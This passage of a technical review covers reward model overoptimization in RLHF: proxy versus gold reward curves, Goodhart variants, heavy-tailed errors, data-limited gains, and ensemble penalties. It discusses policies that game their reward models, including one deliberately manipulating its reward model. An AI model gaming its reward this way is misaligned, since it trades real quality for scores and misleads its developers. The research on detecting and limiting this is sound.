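The proxy score is hard to predict. In the length example, where scores are normally distributed, the proxy score of the best draft rises almost linearly with d, by about 0.66 points per unit. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n proxy curves also looked straight, but they bent slightly downward, and a straight line fitted them poorly. The gold formulas, fitted to the proxy scores with a much smaller β, bent too much and underestimated the scores at large distances. The researchers did not determine why, but scores that are not quite normally distributed would be enough to bend the line.

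### Repeated rounds of labeling

Gao and colleagues also used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate how much it helps to repeat the whole cycle, with new labels and a new proxy each time. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k rounds, each of length d/k. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds together gain

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The formula for k rounds gives βd log k more gold reward than a single round over the same distance d. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, and a distance of 4.5, a single round gives 1.8 standard deviations and four rounds give 2.5 more.

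The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. It also can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, since log k grows without limit. With many short rounds, the policy would stay near the start of the curve, where the formula fails.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, the gold model labeled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

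After one round, gold reward collapsed once KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and it ended below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, as long as each round restarted from the initial policy. Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds so far gave the best results. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

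The formula predicts shrinking gains, with a second round adding 0.69βd and a fourth only 0.29βd. But the experiment isn't a clean test of the formula, which describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended, because its most successful policies restarted each round. By the fourth round, the pooled proxy also had four times as many labels, which should improve it anyway.

Wolf and colleagues got their worst results when they continued from the latest policy. KL divergence accumulated from round to round, the answers became less varied, and average gold reward in the third and fourth rounds stayed at or below zero. The new proxies could not repair a policy that had already overoptimized. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies worked better and improved steadily, but did not match a full restart. A developer who relies on new labels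 should therefore also keep the initial policy, or at least stop each round before the policy deteriorates.

### Optimization without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on preference data. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the ideal optimizer under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(r/b), with b here as the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

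r(y) = b·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt

The policy's probabilities imply a score for every answer. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimization in these algorithms too. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. As KL divergence increased, the models' win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. Models with weak penalties were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so they were unlikely to have been memorizing it.

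Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as their formula, and it matches their best-of-n formula apart from a constant. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which of the two formulas is better.

The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made no difference. In DPO, however, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy may help for the same reason a larger proxy does.

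Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a prompt that has only three possible answers. One labeler prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares either with the third. DPO fits these labels best when the first two answers are equally likely, so a policy that nearly always gives the third answer can fit as well as one that never does. In a small artificial task, all three training methods shifted probability to sequences that were absent from the preference data.

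### Gold reward that levels off

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues found a much smaller decline in gold reward. They trained a Qwen policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama policy with 1 billion, each against a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy, and ran each of the four combinations three times. Each run had 600 steps, with eight answers to each of 64 prompts per step and a KL penalty throughout. The two proxies were equally accurate on held-out pairs.

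To describe the results, they defined a capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

Both gains are measured from the start of optimization on the same scale. The index is 0 if gold reward has risen as much as proxy reward, 1 if gold reward is back at its starting value, and above 1 if it has fallen below that value. In the length example, the index is 0 at n = 16, 0.75 at n = 1,000 and 1.05 at n = 60,000. Quality starts falling well before n = 1,000, so an index below 1 does not mean optimization is still helping.

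| Policy | Proxy | Capture index at step 600 | KL divergence at step 600 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 112 to 119 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 112 to 119 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 179 to 261 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 179 to 261 |

The KL column gives the range for each policy across its two proxies. Between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gain in gold reward. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher figures for Llama to its weaker initial policy, which they think left less real quality to gain. Checking a random fifth of the training answers with the gold model lowered the index for the Qwen policy and proxy from 0.41 to 0.11.

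Gold reward hardly fell. In the first run with the Qwen policy and proxy, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while proxy reward kept rising. Across the main runs, gold reward fell by between 0.00 and 0.10 standard deviations from its peak to the end of training. Wang and colleagues smoothed the curves before measuring this drop, because noise inflates a curve's highest point. In simulations with no real decline, the average measured drop was 0.09 without smoothing and 0.02 with it, so the smallest drops in the real runs could be noise.

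Best-of-n sampling produced no decline either, but 256 drafts correspond to at most 4.5 nats. Gao and colleagues went up to 10 nats, and the peak in the invented best-of-n example above is at 6.25 nats.

### What decides between a plateau and a fall

How gold reward changes with optimization depends on how gold and proxy scores are related among the answers the policy currently gives. As Wahi points out, an imperfect proxy does not by itself produce any particular curve. An ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(s·r), where r is the proxy score and a larger s means more optimization. As s increases, average gold reward changes at a rate exactly equal to the covariance between the two scores under the current policy. Gold reward therefore rises when the covariance is positive, is flat when it is zero, and falls when it is negative.

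In the length example, the covariance is positive as long as the average answer is shorter than 150 words. It reaches zero at 150 words, after 2 nats of optimization, and then turns negative because each extra word lowers quality. If quality instead stays the same beyond 150 words, the covariance shrinks toward zero but never turns negative, so gold reward levels off. The proxy and its preference data are identical in both cases, and the developer could not tell from answers of 50 to 150 words which curve to expect.

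Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true reward can change as n increases in best-of-n sampling. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In one experiment, they built a proxy that matched the true reward except among its highest-scoring answers, where higher proxy scores meant lower true reward. True reward rose and then fell as n increased. When n is large enough, best-of-n almost always returns an answer from the top of the proxy's ranking, so the quality of those answers determines the true reward.

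Khalaf and colleagues state as a theorem that gold reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases, whatever the true reward, but this is too general. Suppose the half of a policy's answers that the proxy scores lowest are bad, the next 40% good, the next 9.9% bad and the top 0.1% good. If the proxy picks the highest-scoring draft, the chance of returning a good answer is 40% with one draft, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, as in the length example. Without that assumption, a developer who sees gold reward level off or fall can't be sure that the trend will continue.

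How far the policy moves also matters. Wang and colleagues attribute their plateau in gold reward to the KL penalty, which limits that distance. Their evidence is weak. Gold reward dropped by at most 0.007 standard deviations with penalties 2 and 10 times the usual strength, and by 0.067 with a penalty one fifth the usual strength. But they ran each of the stronger penalties only once per setting, the run with the weaker penalty was exploratory, and 0.067 is within the range of the main runs. The penalty also can't have stopped the policy from changing, since proxy reward kept rising after gold reward leveled off.

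The plateau could also be the peak of a curve that would later fall. Under Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, a policy 20% beyond the peak distance has 44% more KL divergence but loses only 2% of its peak gain. At twice the peak distance, it loses 39%. A run that ends soon after the peak would look flat under either explanation, and 600 steps may not have been enough to tell them apart. These runs also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, which limited how much padding the policies could add.

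Better proxies generally delay the fall in gold reward or make it smaller. In Wang and colleagues' best-of-64 tests, increasing the proxies' training data from 5,000 to 20,000 and then to 80,000 pairs lowered the average capture index from 0.42 to 0.25 and then to 0.17. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise reports less reward hacking with its strongest reward model in its comparison of training methods.

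A judge that is more accurate on a fixed set of pairs doesn't always train a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories using language models as judges, which pick the better of two stories. The gold standard was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. Some of the smaller judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on pairs of human-written stories, but the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold judge was also verdict-only, which may have favored the verdict-only judges, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

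Training a reasoning judge also did not prevent a steep fall in gold rating. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on the gold-labeled pairs from 60% to 83%. The policy optimized against the trained judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 Elo points, then dropped to 501 by step 460. The policy optimized against the untrained judge had a lower peak, but its rating at step 460 was 542.

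## Why the proxy and the gold standard come apart

Gold reward can fall behind the proxy score for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways selecting for a measure can break its link to the goal. Gao and colleagues later applied these four categories to reward models.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

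Regressional Goodhart is the noise effect described earlier: choosing the highest score also favors errors that happen to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In the first, the proxy is too simple, which causes little error in ordinary cases but large errors in extreme ones. In the second, the relationship changes, as when a wind gauge starts to read low because the wind is faster than it can withstand. The length example is the second type, because extra length stops helping at 150 words.

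Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. For example, raising students' grades does not teach them anything. Gao and colleagues suggest that answer length might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. If so, making an answer longer does not improve it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy can then raise an answer's score by adding an apology, whether or not the answer is good.

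Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. The standard illustration is a story from colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and some people began breeding them. The equivalent here would be a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model.

Several of these effects can occur in one training run, but they should produce different gold curves, so the shape of a curve gives some evidence about its cause.

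### What noise can explain

Gao and colleagues' noise formula applies to a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If both average zero and have equal variances, a proxy score of 3 predicts a gold reward of 1.5. An answer could score 3 with a gold reward of 3 and no noise, or with 1.5 of each, among other combinations. If both variances are 1, the second combination is about nine times as likely as the first, because two moderately unusual values are more common than one very unusual value.

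If the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected gold reward is half the proxy score. A proxy score of 6 predicts a gold reward of 3, so expected gold reward never falls as the proxy score rises. The best of 1,000 drafts by proxy score has an average proxy score of about 4.6 and an average gold reward of 2.3. Selecting with a perfect proxy would give an average gold reward of 3.2. Noise therefore lowers the gold reward of the selected draft and makes that draft look twice as good as it is.

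Correlated errors don't change this much as long as everything is normally distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow the error to depend on the gold reward. If a is the variance of the gold reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then at high scores gold reward changes by

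(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

for each point of proxy score. This is positive whenever gold reward varies more than the error. It can be negative if the errors are large and strongly favor bad answers. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give a slope of −0.25. But jointly normal variables always have a straight-line relationship, so gold reward would then fall from the start. Normal errors can't produce a curve that rises, peaks and falls.

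Other independent errors can produce a plateau. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider quality that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with exponentially distributed errors. If the errors average 0.2, the expected quality is about 0.81 for every score above 1, whether the score is 1.1 or 5.

Since their gold curves did fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that well-behaved noise was not the only cause. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. They associate this effect with β in their formulas for gold reward. They think noise affects α, making the initial slope of the gold curve differ from the slope of the proxy curve. They also note that, under their formula, repeated rounds of labeling reduce only the loss connected with β. However,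 they reached this explanation by elimination and did not measure the reward model's errors on familiar and unfamiliar answers separately.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports results that fit the same explanation. A judge scored answers against lists of criteria, and the researchers tested the policies on questions from a different source than the training questions, where the damage was largest. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within the 600 steps of training.

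Wahi cautions that distance from the initial policy is only part of the explanation. A proxy can also have large errors on answers that the initial policy sometimes writes, and optimization can exploit these errors by making those answers more common.

### Rare answers with extreme errors

A few very large errors can produce a rise and fall even if they are unrelated to quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact for 999 answers in 1,000. The remaining answer triggers a flaw in the reward model and receives a bonus unrelated to its quality. These bonuses vary enormously in size but always exceed any real difference in quality.

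| Drafts per prompt (n) | Chance that at least one draft triggers the flaw | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.0 |

With 5,000 drafts, the largest bonus nearly always decides the choice, and the chosen answer is no better on average than a first draft. The best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of only 7.5 nats from the initial policy.

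*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial policy, with average quality no higher than the initial policy's. This holds when, under the initial policy, the proxy score has a finite average and a heavy upper tail, while true quality has a light tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the value grows. Wealth is a familiar example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. The result does not require the proxy's errors to be independent of quality.

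Such a policy gives more probability to answers that score above some very high threshold t, so that they appear with probability c/t for some constant c. Each scores more than t, so together they raise the average score by roughly c or more, however high the threshold. As t grows, the policy produces these answers less often, so the KL divergence shrinks.

For example, if the score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. If the policy gives such answers 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 15 points, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Giving answers that score above a million once in 100,000 times produces the same rise, at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a 15-point rise would require a divergence of more than 110 nats.

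A KL penalty therefore does not help. At any practical penalty strength, a divergence of 0.0003 nats incurs almost no penalty, and a higher threshold makes the penalty smaller still. The penalty limits how often the policy's behavior changes, but the damage comes from how wrong the score is when it does.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, in which case quality could still improve. They consider failure more likely when developers cap the KL divergence and then maximize the score. Developers can rule out this type of failure by capping the score, but this causes problems when real outcomes are themselves heavy-tailed. If a trading program's rewards are clipped, for example, a huge loss is penalized no more than a large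 one.

Kwa and colleagues also checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores on the written text looked approximately normal, but the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring text. A policy that gave the best text they found 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the initial policy but raise its average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so extreme scores could still exist.

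Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. Yet gold-model scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, although the OpenAI reward models used in those experiments might also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

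Dependence between error and quality can do harm even when errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for answers within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Answers that score at least 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score at least 3 average only 0.34, because most of them are mediocre answers with large positive noise. Average quality thus falls over the range that matters in practice. It eventually approaches 1, because the most extreme scores come from the better of the mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues, who use this example, mistakenly state that it approaches 0.

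When the proxy's errors are both heavy-tailed and larger for worse answers, optimization makes answers worse than they were at the start. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, in one such case, expected quality falls to its minimum as the proxy score rises.

### How much gain the preference data can support

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues asked how much gold reward any method could gain from a given amount of preference data. Their answer is that the gain grows roughly as

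√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence the developer allows.

The analysis uses a simplified model of language with a large collection of possible answers, each with an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. Before the prompt arrives, someone chooses M pairs of answers without knowing their rewards, and each pair receives a label. The policy then chooses an answer based on the labels and the prompt. The gain is the expected gold reward of this answer minus that of an answer from an initial policy that ignores rewards.

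The first proof leads to the limit given earlier for a KL budget of K, σ√(2K).

1. Under the initial policy, the chosen answer's gold reward is an ordinary normal draw. The average of exp(t × gain) is then exp(t²σ²/2) for any positive number t.
2. A general inequality states that the average of any quantity f under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the second.
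3. Setting f = t × gain and dividing by t gives the bound from the previous section, K/t + tσ²/2, whose smallest value is σ√(2K).

The second proof ignores the KL budget and limits the gain by the number of labels.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers.
2. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing an unlabeled answer gains nothing on average.
3. On average, at most 2pM of the labeled answers suit the prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these.
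4. If Z is the gain from the best one, exp(tZ) is at most the sum of exp(t × gain) over all of them, plus 1 for the option of gaining nothing. The average of this sum is at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2).
5. Taking the logarithm, dividing by t and again choosing the best t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Both limits apply, so the gain cannot exceed the smaller one. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which reveals the complete ranking. Given a prompt, the policy draws a random group of the suitable answers, as large as the KL budget allows, and returns the highest-ranked. When K and the number of suitable ranked answers are large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The same holds for noisy labels if the policy ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, but this may take many more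 comparisons.

The second limit grows very slowly because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. If 100 labeled answers suit a typical prompt, the limit is 3.0 standard deviations, and doubling it would take about 100 million suitable answers. The result also implies that the KL budget should be about log(pM). With a made-up p of 0.01, 300,000 comparisons support about 8 nats, or best-of-n with roughly 8,000 drafts. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one cannot add much.

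However, these limits describe the best possible use of the data. A policy that makes the best use of it can stop changing, so the limits don't imply that gold reward falls once the budget is too large. A decline must come from how a particular proxy scores answers.

### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M with the 70-billion-parameter gold model and the proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They then fitted a + b·f(M), with four choices of f, to the results of ten proxies. They also repeated the analysis with exponential reweighting of the sampled answers, which approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

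The table gives R², the share of the variation that each formula explains, for four of their ten settings.

| Proxy parameters | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
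| 4 billion | Noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M but are much less decisive between √log M and log M. For the smallest proxy, the two fit almost equally well, with log M fitting slightly better when labels are noisy, and none of the differences is statistically significant. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M fits significantly better. Noisy labels lower the R² of √log M to between 0.947 and 0.963, which Aouad and colleagues attribute to the extra data needed for the noise to average out. They did not test the largest proxy with noisy labels.

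A near-tie was likely with this range of data. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.5 to 3.6. Plotted against each other, they lie almost on a straight line, deviating in the middle by about 4% of the range. Because a and b are free parameters, either quantity would fit the data about equally well. Distinguishing them reliably would take far more comparisons or a much smaller starting point, where the proxies have learned little.

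The experiment also differs from the theory, so the proofs don't fully explain why the formula describes the results well. The researchers always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covers 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The gain from more data could therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. In the theory, labels carry no information about unlabeled answers, but the test used new prompts with new answers. Any gain there depends on the proxy's ability to generalize, which the theory represents only through p. The gold scores were not normally distributed either. On all four prompts the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail on the low side.

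### Scores that do not overpromise

The policy that comes close to the limit uses a proxy that scores each answer by its posterior mean, the answer's expected gold reward given all the labels. Aouad and colleagues show that with this proxy, the policy's average gold reward equals its average proxy reward, provided the policy chooses answers based only on the prompt and the labels.

The policy uses the labels to choose an answer, and every answer's score already reflects those labels. Choosing the highest-scoring answer therefore adds no new information about its quality, and its expected gold reward still equals its score. If optimization raises the average score by 2 points, expected gold reward also rises by 2 points.

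In the example where gold reward and noise have equal variance, an answer with a raw score of 3 has a posterior mean of 1.5. *Embedded Agency* recommends this Bayesian correction for regressional Goodhart, which it describes as the easiest of the four kinds to correct. When every answer has the same amount of noise, the correction changes the scores but not their order, so best-of-n picks the same answer with a more accurate score.

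The order of the answers changes when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the gold rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One answer has a raw score of 3 with a noise variance of 4, and another has a raw score of 2 with a noise variance of 0.25. Their posterior means are 0.6 and 1.6, so the answer with the lower raw score is the better choice. If the labels carry no information about an answer, its posterior mean is the average gold reward, 0, even if a curve fitted to other answers predicts a different value.

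Aouad and colleagues use the equality only as a step in their proof, but it also implies that if a proxy gave every answer its correct posterior mean, optimizing it could not lower expected gold reward while raising the score. Overoptimization therefore comes from scores that stay high where data are absent, instead of moving back toward the average. The score of 8.0 for a 400-word answer in the length example is one of these. A developer who thought that quality beyond 150 words was as likely to fall as to rise would expect that answer to score about 3.0, the same as a 150-word answer. Optimizing a policy against that expectation would not push its answers beyond 150 words.

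Trained reward models generally don't compute posterior means. Their training maximizes the probability of the recorded labels, and nothing in that objective lowers the score of an answer unlike any in the data, so that score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Aouad and colleagues trained their own proxies this way, so the equality does not apply to their experiment.

Reducing all scores by the same factor is not enough. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies to fit held-out pairs, and gold reward still fell as the rescaled score rose. The held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so they could not be used to determine how much to reduce the scores of unfamiliar answers. A correction has to vary with how much information the data provide about each answer, which requires some estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Pessimistic estimates subtract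 a further margin on top of this correction.

The argument also depends on correct assumptions about answers nobody has labeled. If the developer in the length example wrongly assumed that quality keeps rising with length, the posterior mean for 400 words would be 8.0 again. Even with correct assumptions, the equality holds only on average over the possible gold rewards and labels, so in any single run the chosen answers may be better or worse than their scores.

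### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct the reward model for distribution shift without collecting any new labels. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, retrains the reward model on the original pairs, but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

(π(A) / π₀(A)) × (π(B) / π₀(B))

where π is the current policy, π₀ the initial one, and A and B the two answers. If the current policy is three times as likely to write each answer, the pair counts nine times. With unlimited data, the reweighted reward model would converge on the best fit for the current policy's answers. With limited data, a few pairs with huge weights can dominate the training, so the researchers' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight.

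They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. At the start of each stage, they also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy, since the new reward model should be accurate near it. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled about 278,000 pairs and later judged how often the policy's answers beat the reference answers.

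| Task | Policy | Win rate with ordinary reinforcement learning | Win rate after three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot | Pythia, 1 billion | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 69.5% |

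The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. The method also worked when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, with a win rate of 70.4% compared with 57.0% for ordinary training. Retraining the reward model added about 19% to the total running time.

Much of the improvement came from the new KL penalty rather than the reweighting. In a separate comparison on the summarization task, ordinary training reached a win rate of 59.6%, and changing only the penalty's reference point raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Each figure comes from a single run, and results for the full method varied by two to three percentage points between runs, so the effect of reweighting alone is uncertain.

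The weights in these experiments were also nearly equal. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues limited each weight to at most 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. No weight then exceeds 1.003, and a pair that the current policy is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to produce than the initial policy still has a weight of about 0.9. Flattening the weights less did not consistently improve the results. The experiments therefore support the training procedure as a whole, but they are weak evidence for the theory behind it.

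*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds the policy's internal activations to the reward model during training, so that the scores can adapt as the policy changes. The paper reports that the activations for the same answer differed considerably between training steps, and that activations also differed between normal and overoptimized answers.

Reweighting existing labels can help when the reward model is too simple to fit every region equally well, but it can't add information the labels lack. In the length example, it would give more weight to answers of 140 or 150 words, but the data would still contain no 400-word answers, so the reward model would still have to extrapolate to score one.

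## Reward model ensembles and disagreement penalties

To correct inflated scores on unfamiliar answers, a developer needs to know how uncertain the reward model is about each one, but an ordinary reward model returns only a score. The most common solution is to train several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and use the spread of their scores for an answer to estimate uncertainty. The developer then combines the scores into a single reward, often with a rule that lowers the reward when the models disagree.

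### Why models trained on the same data disagree

In the length example, the preference data contain only answers of 50 to 150 words. A reward model that gives 0.02 points per word at every length fits these data. So do a model whose scores stop rising at 150 words and one whose scores fall by 0.02 per word beyond 150. All three assign the same probabilities to the recorded labels, but they score a 400-word answer at 8.0, 3.0 and −2.0 respectively.

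What a reward model learns depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values of its output layer and the order of the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size for each task. On the two tasks with human preference labels, the accuracy of same-sized models on held-out pairs had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two models with separately pretrained bases each picked the best of the same 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

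Disagreement is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels. In the length example, if people labeled 400-word answers, the three models could no longer all fit the data. But if people are evenly split between two answers, every member will learn to score them equally given enough data, so the members will agree even though the next person's choice is as unpredictable as before. With limited data, the two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate because noisy labels can also increase disagreement among the members.

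The estimate fails if the members extrapolate in the same way. If all of them learned to add 0.02 points per word at every length, they would all score the 400-word answer 8.0, and the ensemble would be no safer than a single model.

### Rules for combining the scores

The simplest way to combine the ensemble members' scores is to take their mean. Other rules take the median or the minimum. Two others subtract an uncertainty penalty from the mean. One subtracts the variance of the scores multiplied by a weight λ, and the other subtracts their standard deviation.

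Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same prompt. Answer A receives 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.0. Answer B receives 4.0, 3.8, −1.0, 3.9 and 4.3.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Better answer by this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 3.0 | B |
| Median | 2.0 | 3.9 | B |
| Minimum | 1.9 | −1.0 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.998 | 0.986 | A |
| Mean − standard deviation | 1.94 | 0.99 | A |

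B's scores have a variance of 4.028, almost all of it due to the third member, so the variance penalty is 2.014 at a weight of λ = 0.5. A's variance is only 0.004. A scores higher than B after the penalty only if λ is above about 0.25. At λ = 0.1, B scores 2.60 and A scores 2.00.

A is the right choice if the third model gave B such a low score because of a real flaw that the other four models miss. If the third model is simply wrong, the cautious rules reject a much better answer.

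A high outlier increases the variance as much as a low outlier of the same size. Suppose answer C has one high outlier, with scores of 2.0, 2.2, 7.0, 2.1 and 1.7. C has the same mean and variance as B, so its penalized score is also 0.986. But four members score C about the same as A, and its minimum is 1.7. The minimum protects well against a single inflated score, because it is high only if every member's score is high. If the reward is the mean of five scores, inflating one of them by 10 points adds 2 points to the reward.

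Using the minimum score requires no penalty weight to tune, but the minimum tends to fall further below the mean as the ensemble grows. If the scores for an answer are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three models, 1.16 with five, and 1.54 with ten.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive three of these rules from one formula. They imagine an opponent who can change how much each member counts in order to make the reward as low as possible. The opponent pays a price of β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights. The opponent's best strategy is to weight each member in proportion to exp(−r/β), where r is that member's score, and the resulting reward is

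−β × log( average of exp(−r/β) over the members )

When β is very large, the weights stay nearly equal, and the reward is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the lowest score, and the reward approaches the minimum. If uncertainty about the reward follows a normal distribution, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

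Ensemble scores are often far from normally distributed, and the variance penalty can then be too harsh. With β = 0.5, the full formula gives answer B a score of −0.20. With the corresponding variance penalty (λ = 1), the score is −1.03, which is lower than any member's score and so could not come from any reweighting of the five members.

The variance estimate is also imprecise. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five ensemble members and normally distributed scores, its typical error is about 71%. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 members.

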